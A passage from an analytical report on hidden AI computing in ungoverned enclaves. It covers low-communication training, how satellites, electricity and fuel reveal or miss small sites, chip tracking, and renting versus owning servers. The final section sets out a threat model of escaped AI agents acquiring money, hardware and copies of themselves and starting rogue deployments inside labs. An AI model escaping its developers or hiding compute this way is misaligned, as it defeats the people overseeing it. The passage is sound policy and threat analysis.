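All these runs were small by frontier standards. Covenant-72B used about a fortieth of GPT-4's training compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's. Its 20 servers would draw about 400 kilowatts, including cooling and losses. A single 1-megawatt site could do the same amount of calculation in three weeks. Pluralis-8B was even smaller. Its reported speed and efficiency imply that the machines online at any one time together had about as much computing power as 41 H100s, fewer than the 100-kilowatt site could run.

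### What limits a group of sites

With DiLoCo, each site must hold the whole model and the extra data that training needs. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1.1 terabytes, which fits in one server with eight B200s. A model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, which would take 11 of these servers. The 1-megawatt site could power all 11, but the 100-kilowatt site could power only five.

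Avraham and colleagues avoided this limit by dividing Pluralis-8B into seven slices and giving each machine only one. The machines had to pass intermediate results to each other throughout every training step. Compressing these results about a hundredfold made the traffic manageable, but the run was still over a third less efficient than a centralised cluster.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train across sites. When an ordinary model has more weights, its updates take longer to send, but each training step also takes longer. A mixture-of-experts model has quick training steps for its size, but the sites still have to exchange changes to all its weights. For a trillion weights at 4 bits each, every transfer would take 11 hours at 100 megabits a second. In Charles and colleagues' simulation, DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, needed 1.7 gigabits a second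 to spend half its time training, even with 300 steps between exchanges. Llama 3, an ordinary model with 405 billion weights, needed 0.7 gigabits a second.

Each added site also contributes less than the one before. In the original experiments, perplexity fell from 15.02 with eight copies to 14.91 with 16, but was 14.96 with 64, although 64 copies used eight times as much compute as eight. Epoch AI estimates from Charles and colleagues' results that going from one copy to eight wastes as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Its extrapolation to 10,000 copies gives a factor of 6, which implies

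compute penalty ≈ 1.5^(log₈ n)

for n copies. Twenty copies would therefore need about 1.8 times as much compute as one. This may be too pessimistic for large models. With eight copies, the increase in error fell from 3.9% for a model with 35 million weights to 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion.

Slow and failing sites also delay training, because the original method waits for every site before it merges their work. If each of 20 sites is running 90% of the time, and their outages are independent, all 20 are running at the same time only 12% of the time.

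Google's newer method, Decoupled DiLoCo, merges the updates that have arrived and lets the missing sites catch up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, in which the method used 88% of the available computing time productively. Ordinary training used 58% productively when it could drop failed machines and 27% when it couldn't.

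Merging too early can make the model worse. In a test that combined fast and slow chips, waiting for all eight groups before each merge kept the chips busy for only 84% of the available time. Merging as soon as one group was ready kept them busy the whole time, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short wait so that more groups could join each merge brought the score back up to 37.0 and still left no chips idle.

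Other researchers let each site exchange updates with only some of the others, a method known as gossip. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that this uses chips more efficiently when links are slow, in tests on models with up to about a billion weights. *SPICE* (November 2026) found that sending fewer changes to more neighbours worked better than sending more changes to fewer. These methods help with limited bandwidth and unreliable links, but the operator still has to obtain all the chips.

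### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training used about 1,000 times more compute and was growing 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, training over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last that long, because someone would have to supply the chips. It looked at two large networks for comparison. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A training network that fast could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training took. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing. From these examples,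 Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

The starting point for that estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI puts the speed of the largest network, which trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second. But Epoch's growth range is consistent only with a speed about a tenth of that, which also fits the run's published batch sizes and times. Growth also appears to have slowed. Another twentyfold increase would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and Covenant-72B used less than a twentieth of that.

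### Does this make hidden computing dangerous?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want inspectors to rule out large, decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth training to make any limit on compute harder to enforce, since a violator no longer needs one large facility.

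This research is mostly about what governments could do. A state that secretly kept 20,000 chips could divide them among four sites and connect the sites with its own fibre. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site with 5,000 H100s would need 7.5 megawatts, far more than any known mine in Abkhazia has drawn.

Others argue that the difficulty of obtaining chips and coordinating sites will keep such networks small. Epoch AI expects chip supply to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, and Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can still control that supply. MIRI doubts that tens of thousands of locations could be kept secret. That concern applies less to a network of 20 sites, but such a network would still need 20 sets of local protectors, any of whom could withdraw their support.

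Both sides could be right about different actors. Low-communication training makes it much easier for a government that already has thousands of chips to hide a large run, but it does little for a militia with only a few servers.

### Twenty 1-megawatt sites

Twenty 1-megawatt sites could power about 13,400 H100-equivalents, the same as one 20-megawatt site. The table shows estimates of how much useful training they could do in 90 days if each site loses 10% of its time to failures and exchanges take another 20%, about as much as in INTELLECT-1.

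| | Training compute in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Twenty sites without losses | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| After failures and repairs | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| After time spent on exchanges | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Equivalent in ordinary training, after the penalty for 20 copies | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The 20 sites would do as much useful work as eight sites of the same size without losses. In 90 days they could nearly match the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, but matching Grok 4's would take more than seven years. The failure estimate also assumes steady power, but a fuel blockade would stop all the diesel-powered sites in one border area at once.

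Whether joining the sites would help someone violate a treaty depends on the treaty's compute limit. A single 1-megawatt site could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about six weeks. It would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, while the 20 sites together could do so in about a month. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be out of reach even for the 20 sites together, which would need about eight years.

Splitting the site would make power easier to obtain, since each smaller site could use the size of transformer that a factory has. Losing one site to a raid would reduce the network's capacity by only a twentieth. But the network would need 80–120 technicians and 20–40 engineers, about five times as many as one large site. The chips would cost the same either way.

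A single Starlink dish per site might just be enough for a model with 70 billion weights. If updates were as small as Covenant-72B's, a site would need about 12 minutes to upload its own update and 40 minutes to download those from the other 19 sites, compared with 83 minutes of training per round. But Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps, and it is uncertain whether updates could be compressed as heavily if they were exchanged every 500 steps. Each site would also transfer around 650 gigabytes a day, which could use up its data quota. A large mixture-of-experts model would need fibre.

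The network would be much weaker with the number of chips that compounds could realistically obtain. If each of 20 compounds had one server with eight B200s, together they would have the same hardware as the Covenant-72B run, which produced a model about as good as Llama 2. With ten servers each, they could do the equivalent of about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training in 90 days. Any one of those servers could instead run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took twice that much compute to train and is free to download.

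## Judge whether the site would be noticed

An AI site gives off heat, uses electricity or fuel, and employs people who may talk. Outsiders can pick up these signs even where no government is in control. Around Myawaddy, analysts, journalists and workers have documented the compounds' buildings, internet links and generators. Whether any of these observers would recognise an AI site is less certain, and depends mainly on its size.

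### What a satellite image shows

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how large data centers look in images whose pixels cover 50 centimetres or less. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area and has a flat, pale roof. It often has a substation nearby, which is an open concrete lot with steel frames and transformers. Backup generators look like plain boxes in neat rows. Cooling towers have large round fans on top, while the smaller fans of air-cooled chillers show up clearly only in images sharper than 30 centimetres. A building of similar size with only trucks around it is probably a warehouse.

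That guide covers data centers of at least 50–100 megawatts, and it warns that such images are poorly suited to finding a data center from scratch. Epoch AI also relies on permits and company statements, which a militia enclave is unlikely to provide. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss data centers not mentioned in any news report, rumour or database, and that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Even for sites it finds, its estimates of cooling capacity can be off by a factor of two.

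The images are fairly cheap. Prices start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering all 8,700 square kilometres of Abkhazia would cost at least about $130,000. Sharper images can cost more than ten times as much. The main difficulty is telling an AI site from other buildings.

### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes, using their figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. They conclude that satellites can still find most facilities of about 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

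| Power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar from above | What has a similar electricity load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of that size | Other large data centers, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Large hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
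| 100 kilowatts | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Any mid-size business, or a 12-metre container | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

The 10-megawatt facility stands out because it has so much cooling for its size. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 100-kilowatt facility has nothing distinctive about it, since 43% of American commercial buildings have the same type of air conditioning.

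The largest reference site, at 20 megawatts, is therefore big enough for satellites to find. The largest known mines in ungoverned territory, at roughly 3 to 7 megawatts, are in the size range where detection becomes unreliable.

The 10-megawatt boundary rests largely on one test. Researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

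Four facilities are too few to establish a detection rate. If a program misses all n facilities in a test, the highest detection rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For four facilities this is 53%, so the program might really find half of all small sites. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's performance could change anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't state how many larger facilities the program found. If it found 20, it could still miss up to 14% of all large sites.

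The test also gives little information about sites whose owners are trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. But they note that intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than the published ones.

False alarms are a further problem. If a territory has 50,000 buildings and a program wrongly flags one in a thousand, it would produce about 50 false alarms, and at most one of its flags would be the real site. An assessor needs a second, independent source to tell which flag, if any, is real.

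### What heat reveals

Satellites struggle to detect the heat from a small site. Teague and colleagues put the resolution of thermal images from Landsat-8, a widely used satellite, at 100 metres. At midday, the area covered by one pixel receives about 10 megawatts of sunlight, so a 1-megawatt site would add only a tenth to that. Images taken at night avoid this problem, but monsoon clouds around Myawaddy can still block the view.

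Newer satellites take much sharper thermal images. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Thermal images can show whether equipment is running, which ordinary photographs can't. But the Rockdale mine is one of the largest in the United States. The outdoor cooling units at a 100-kilowatt site might fill only a pixel or two, about the same as those of a small hotel.

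Diesel generators make a site easier to see. The 1-megawatt site would burn diesel containing about 65 megawatt-hours of energy a day, so it would give off an average of 2.7 megawatts of heat. The same site on grid power would give off about 1 megawatt.

### Electricity and fuel in a poor, dark district

AI servers running around the clock draw nearly as much power at night as by day, whereas most buildings use much less at night. A steady megawatt is hard to distinguish from a hospital's load in a city, but it would stand out more in a poor rural district. If a household uses 200 watts on average, a megawatt equals the demand of 5,000 homes, and even the 100-kilowatt site would double the demand of a village with 500 homes. The people who maintain the line would almost certainly know about such a load.

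However, an outside investigator can't demand their records, and monitoring electricity use requires the utility's cooperation. A supplier across the border may be more helpful. A new 1-megawatt load would have added 5% to what Thailand sold to the border areas before it cut the power, and more than that at a single supply point. It would have been easiest to spot in the early morning, when other customers use the least.

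Generators would keep the site's power use off the utility's meter, but they need fuel. The 1-megawatt site would need one tanker every five days, which could pass for deliveries to a small filling station. The 20-megawatt site would need more than four tankers a day, so drivers and checkpoint guards would soon know that it used far more fuel than its neighbours.

Generators are also visible from the air. In April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permission for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. Similar photographs could show the engines at a gas-powered site in ungoverned territory, but the aircraft would need access to the airspace.

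Whether the site would be noticed depends as much on its surroundings as on its equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparisons come from American buildings, and a remote rural district may have no large hospital or supermarket. A row of chillers beside a lone building there would attract more attention than their figures suggest. But a large scam compound already has many times the cooling that the 1-megawatt site needs, so the extra heat from the servers would hardly show. Night-light analysis wouldn't reveal the servers either.

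### What illegal mining shows about detection

Malaysia has the best evidence on how often small computing sites get caught. Its national utility told parliament in November 2025 that it had detected 13,827 premises suspected of illegal cryptocurrency mining, according to DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025). The energy ministry put the utility's losses from stolen electricity at more than $1 billion between 2020 and August 2025. A telecoms expert at the University of Malaya told DW that this was probably a lower bound because it leaves out undetected sites.

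Many of these sites were small. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that 75,578 machines were seized in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid. At 3.3 kilowatts each, 25 machines would draw about 82 kilowatts, slightly less than the smallest reference site. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that police in the state of Johor seized 71 machines from four premises in July 2026, after about a month of operation. At the same power per machine, that is about 60 kilowatts per site.

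So investigators do find sites of a size that satellites can't distinguish from ordinary businesses. They can do so largely because the miners steal their electricity. A utility can compare the power it sends down a line with the power it bills:

missing energy = energy sent out − energy billed − normal losses.

When this figure rises, inspectors know which line to check. A site that pays for its electricity or runs on its own generators doesn't raise it. The Malaysian record is therefore good evidence that a functioning utility can find electricity thieves, but weak evidence that anyone would find a site that pays a militia's power company.

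Detection can also take much longer than it did in Johor. The reported losses come to about $72,000 per suspected site. If the sites were as large as the average raid suggests and electricity was worth 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average site had been running on stolen electricity for about a year. Some would have run for much longer.

Malaysia also shows that finding a site does not guarantee its closure. The 3,049 raids equal only about 22% of the number of suspected premises, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ and one raid can cover several addresses. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports 629 arrests, about one for every five raids. Malaysian police can enter any of these buildings, whereas an enclave's own authorities may be protecting the site.

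### Construction, maintenance and people

Construction is often easier to see than operation. When the company Khazna built a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, free satellite images with 10-metre pixels showed the outline of the site as work began in October 2024. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that even the foundations were unfinished. After the roof was built, satellite images could no longer show the inside.

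A small site in a new 2,000-square-metre building would cover only 20 pixels in a free satellite image, so an analyst could see that the building was new but not what it was for. If the operator puts servers into an existing office or mine, the only visible changes may be new cooling equipment and perhaps a larger transformer.

The seabed offers a useful comparison because it seems like an ideal hiding place. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could secretly train a model there with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. They found that satellites would probably not notice the heat of a running cluster. The warming of the water is roughly

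temperature rise = heat / (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width × mixing depth).

A 200-megawatt cluster would warm the water by 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation. This assumes that the cluster is 100 metres wide, the mixing depth is 10 metres and the current is a slow 0.17 metres a second. A 20-megawatt site would warm the water by only 0.03°C. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the larger cluster's transformers from perhaps 5–20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the sound alone wouldn't identify a data center.

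Building and maintaining the cluster would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20–30 of those can lay the power cables such a cluster needs. Satellites can track these ships, and repairs would bring ships back repeatedly. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or data centers disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. A disguised building can receive equipment in normal shipments, and workers can come and go without attracting attention.

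That leaves the workers themselves as a source. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects interviews and programs that protect whistleblowers to be effective against many kinds of violation. Larger sites have more potential informants. If each person who knows about a site has a chance q of revealing it in a given year, and n people know, the chance that at least one does so is

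1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 5%, the chance that someone talks in a given year is about 10% with two people at the smallest reference site, 30% with the seven or so technical staff at the 1-megawatt site, and 79% with 30 staff at the largest. Guards, drivers and fuel sellers would raise all three figures, though many of these people couldn't tell an AI server from a mining machine. The 5% is only an illustration, but the rate is probably higher in an enclave with trafficked workers than in a company town, because people who escape have reason to talk.

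Other methods can help confirm a suspected site. Sensors near the building can pick up noise and vibration from fans and compressors, but they are little use for searching a whole region. Network traffic gives only a weak sign of training.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Because small sites are so hard to find, some researchers would rather keep track of the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give three reasons:

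- *Buildings are easy to miss.* A cluster of 5,000 chips, big enough to contribute to low-communication training, would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They consider that too little to give a secret site away.
- *Most data centers have nothing to do with AI.* By an estimate from 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' electricity. Inspectors would spend much of their time in irrelevant buildings, some of which house secret government networks.
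- *Few factories make the chips.* Inspectors would need to watch fewer than 20 chip plants, compared with hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centers.

Better chips strengthen the first reason every year. Scher and Thiergart use a growth factor of 1.6 a year for work per watt, and Epoch AI estimates about 1.4 for leading chips. At these rates, a calculation that takes 10 megawatts today will take 1 megawatt in five to seven years. The same computing would then fit into a facility that looks like a hotel from above.

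The main objection is that tracking works best for chips that factories haven't made yet. Around a million existing chips have no known owner, and a wealthy compound needs only a few dozen. Export records can also show that chips are missing without showing where they went. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors should also monitor data center construction, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable against a state trying to cheat.

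Their argument is even stronger for enclaves, since a militia can't make its own chips and its site would probably be smaller than 6 megawatts. The two methods also work well together. A missing shipment of 50 servers gives an investigator a reason to look at a particular border town, where a new transformer and a row of chillers would then be much stronger evidence than they would be on their own.

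### Being seen and being stopped

A site may keep running for years after outsiders identify it. The Myawaddy compounds did, because the militia that protected them had no reason to close them, and Thailand could cut off their supplies but not send in police.

An enemy willing to use force doesn't need police to shut down a site. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage. Brookings calls data centers "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable", because losing the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline even if the chips survive.

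*The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September. That month, Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had recovered by moving to other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. An operator with a single site in an enclave would have no other region to move to.

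If drones could do this to one of the world's richest companies, in countries with modern air defences, a militia could hardly protect a 20-megawatt site. Reinforced buildings and jamming equipment help, but Brookings doubts they would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. The site's transformers and cooling equipment are exposed because they have to stand outdoors or draw in outside air.

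A small site is harder to hit, because a single server can be moved within hours of being located. A 1-megawatt site can't move that fast, but an attacker would have to be sure of the target. Amazon's data centers were publicly known, whereas a hidden site might share a compound with thousands of trafficked workers. Even if it stood alone, it could be hard to distinguish from a hotel or hospital from above, so a government would need a witness or a record of the chips before it could responsibly attack.

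## Compare the site with rented computing

An operator who rents computing has no building to hide or defend. The servers stay in an ordinary data center, and the operator pays by the hour for accelerators or by the token for a model that a company runs. A site in ungoverned territory makes sense only if it is cheaper than renting or offers something the operator can't rent.

### What renting costs in late 2026

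The table gives hourly prices per accelerator. Prices for two AI cloud companies, Nebius and Lambda, come from their own price lists, Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* and Lambda's *AI cloud pricing*. Amazon's prices come from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

| Provider and terms | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, one server with eight accelerators | $3.99 | $6.69 | – |
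| Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| Lambda, cluster of 256 for up to a year | $5.54 | $8.87 | – |
| Amazon, prepaid blocks of time | $5.97 | – | – |
| Nebius, preemptible, lowest price | $0.79 | $0.99 | $0.99 |

Preemptible time is cheap because the provider can take the server back when other customers want it. Its price can change every 15 minutes. Lambda charges more per chip for a cluster than for a single server, presumably because of the fast network between the servers. Separate agents don't need that network, so someone running only separate agents can rent single servers.

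H100 rents have changed a lot. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the average at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. As demand exceeded supply, one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and from February to April nobody could get H100s on demand.

The median rental price of the newest chips has also risen, from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Part of the rise comes from a change in the mix of chips, since hardly anyone was renting out B200s in 2024.

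For light use, paying by the token is cheaper than renting a server. A server with eight B300s rents for $76 an hour at Nebius. At its limit of about 30,000 tokens a second, it generates 108 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 70 cents per million. A single agent generating 30 tokens a second alone on the server would cost about $700 per million. A company that hosts a model for many customers can keep its servers full and charge closer to 70 cents. If it charged $5 per million output tokens, with the accompanying input included, an operator would need about 140 busy agents before renting a whole server became cheaper.

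### One server for a year

Suppose an operator wants one server with eight B300s, enough to run about 380 agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Renting it from Nebius for every hour of a year costs

8 × $9.50 × 8,760 ≈ $666,000.

The alternative is to buy a smuggled server for about $735,000, the middle of the range estimated earlier, and run it on diesel in an enclave. The server draws 20 kilowatts, including cooling and losses, so it needs about 47,000 litres of diesel a year. At $1.75 a litre, halfway between the Thai price and the smugglers' highest price, the fuel costs $83,000 a year.

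The other costs in the table are guesses. They are based on a server that lasts four years and a militia that charges a tenth of the server's price each year for protection. They also include $40,000 for a part-time technician and $25,000 for generators, cooling and a satellite link.

The chance of losing the server matters more than any of these. Permanent faults would stop about 22% of unrepaired servers in a year. A technician with spare parts could fix many of those servers, but police, thieves or the militia could take the machine. The table is based on an assumed 25% annual chance of loss from all causes.

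| Yearly cost | Rented | Owned in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $666,000, everything included | $184,000 |
| Expected loss of the server | – | $184,000 |
| Diesel | – | $83,000 |
| Protection | – | $74,000 |
| Technician | – | $40,000 |
| Generators, cooling and network link | – | $25,000 |
| Total | $666,000 | $590,000 |

On these assumptions, owning is 11% cheaper, but that difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the guesses. The owner also has to pay for the server up front, so the first year requires about $957,000 in cash even if nothing goes wrong.

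If P is the price of the server, R the yearly rent, C the yearly running cost and h the yearly chance of loss, an owner who replaces every lost server breaks even after

years = P / (R − C − hP).

Here that is 735 / (666 − 222 − 184), or 2.8 years. Changing one assumption at a time, renting is cheaper if any of the following holds:

- the operator needs the server for less than 89% of the hours in a year;
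- the project lasts less than 2.8 years;
- the chance of losing the server is above 35% a year;
- the provider gives a discount of more than 11%, and Nebius does advertise discounts for large reservations of several months.

Falling rents would also favor the renter. If the rent for a B300 fell by 20% a year, which is slower than H100 rents fell between late 2023 and early 2026, four years of renting would cost $2.0 million and four years of owning would cost $2.4 million. Cheap grid power would favor the owner. At Transnistria's old tariff of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost $8,000 a year instead of $83,000, and the owner would break even after 2.2 years if the grid stayed up.

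The enclave compares less favorably with renting when the chips are older. Eight H100s at the smugglers' price of $50,000 each would cost the enclave about $355,000 a year on the same assumptions, compared with $280,000 to rent them from Lambda. Renting is far cheaper for work that can stop and restart. At Nebius's lowest preemptible price, a year of eight B300s would cost $69,000, less than the enclave's diesel alone, though an operator could hardly count on that price all year.

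### One megawatt for a year

A 1-megawatt site could power 50 of these servers, which hold 400 B300s in total. Renting 400 B300s at Nebius's list price would cost $33.3 million a year. Owning them would cost about $27.6 million a year, including $4.1 million for diesel, $0.6 million for staff and $0.8 million for the building's conversion and generators.

The saving looks larger than for one server, but it is less certain. One raid could take all 50 servers. The saving would disappear if the yearly chance of loss were 40% instead of 25%, or if fuel blockades kept the site idle for a fifth of the year.

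Training favors renting more clearly because a training run needs the chips for only a limited time. Matching the compute of Kimi K2.5's final training run takes about 4 million H100-hours, which would cost $22.5 million at Lambda's cluster price. The chips for the 1-megawatt site would cost $32–43 million with the smuggling markup, and the run would take eight months on them. A renter could use three times as many chips and finish in under three months.

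### What each option exposes its user to

A company that hosts a model receives every request and can record it. A company that rents out servers usually sees less of what its customers do, but it knows who pays, how much hardware each customer uses and where the connections come from. Either can suspend an account within minutes or hand its records to the police.

Richardson and colleagues argue that governments can use data center operators as record-keepers and enforcers, even abroad. In their data, which end in 2024, American companies operated 56% by value of the foreign projects that reportedly involve AI. Another 25% had no identifiable operator, which limits how far governments could rely on this approach.

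A renter loses less from a suspension than an owner loses from a raid. A renter who pays by the hour loses the unfinished work and the days it takes to find another provider. SemiAnalysis assumes a prepayment of about 25% for contracts of three months or more, so a renter with a one-year contract for the B300 server might lose up to $166,000, compared with the full $735,000 for an owner whose server is seized.

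The owner of a site also depends on the people who protect it, and they can raise their price once the equipment is in place and hard to move. Neighbors can block its fuel supply, and an enemy can bomb the site. Rented servers can be bombed too, but a renter can usually carry on in another region.

A site in ungoverned territory clearly reduces only one risk, that of being identified. But a person in Myawaddy can rent a server or use a hosted model in Europe and stay out of reach of foreign police, as scam workers who use ChatGPT do. Users can shelter in ungoverned territory without putting the computers there, which removes much of the reason to build a site.

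### Customer checks and remote-access rules

Cloud companies differ in how much they ask of new customers and how closely they watch existing ones. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June 2026 that would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. Providers probably had no general duty to report at the time, since the bill would otherwise add little.

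American export law has mostly covered the sale of chips, not the rental of their computing power. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat cloud services as exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau require licenses for remote access and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it was still before Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A brief from the policy institute IAPS, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

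The bureau's rule of 19 November 2026 restricts rented computing indirectly, by controlling chip sales. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in such a country, so the rule covers scam companies with Chinese owners as well as companies from Myanmar or Libya. It does not cover a company from Georgia or Moldova, so it probably does not cover one registered in Abkhazia or Transnistria either, unless its parent is in an embargoed country such as Russia.

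"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 that is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that work as one system count together, and a later change of customers can trigger the requirement too. Data centers already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or risk losing access to future chips.

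A 1-megawatt site filled with H100s would stay slightly below this threshold, but one with 400 B300s would exceed it. A server with eight H100s is only about 1% of the threshold. The rule is aimed at large Chinese customers, and a compound that rented a few servers would hardly affect a provider's total. Servers that stay in the United States also seem to fall outside this control, because they are not exported.

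Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the license requirement for buying chips applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in embargoed countries, wherever those subsidiaries operate. A Myanmar company therefore can't legally avoid the requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary abroad.

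The other rule, in force since January 2026, lets the bureau review exports of H200s and weaker chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Applicants must show that they have customer-identity and remote-access safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. They must also list remote users in eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but not Myanmar or Libya, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

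As of early December 2026, American rules make it hard to buy advanced chips for an enclave but do little to stop someone there from renting a few. Most of the remaining control comes from the providers' own checks.

### Could an AI outside human control get computing?

The same question comes up for AI systems that have escaped their developers. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, saw no decisive barrier to such systems earning money, obtaining hardware and running many copies of themselves. METR also thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. Even so, METR gave low priority to a test threshold specific to this threat and chose to measure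 general abilities such as adaptation.

Critics accept that an escaped AI might earn money from crime, but they think governments could police its payments for computing much more easily. They argue that the AI would be easier to notice as it made more copies of itself, and that companies and governments could keep it from getting most of the chip supply. It would then fall behind AI developers, who have far more computing. Defenders of METR's view reply that there are too many chip sellers and rental companies to control completely, and that a small population of copies could survive even if it never rivaled a major company.

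How much this disagreement matters depends on the number of agents, because the critics' case is strong against a large population but weak against a few servers. A thousand agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro need three B300 servers, which rent for about $2 million a year. If escaped systems were shut out of 99.99% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counts, about 2,000 chips would still be open to them. Those chips could run about 2,800 agents if they were H200s and about 95,000 if they were B300s. But renting 2,000 B300s would cost $166 million a year, and payments of that size are much harder to hide.

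Evidence since 2024 is more about escape, the first step, than about hardware. METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" at all four, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a secondary summary, adds that such deployments would probably fail once people actively investigated them. An AI that starts this way uses its developer's chips, so it doesn't need a rental account or a militia's help.

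Evidence from the chip market supports both sides. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips to China, which suggests that export controls often fail to stop buyers who have money and human helpers. But during the shortage of early 2026, even ordinary customers couldn't rent H100s on demand, and an escaped AI would have had to compete with them.

### When a haven would be worth its cost

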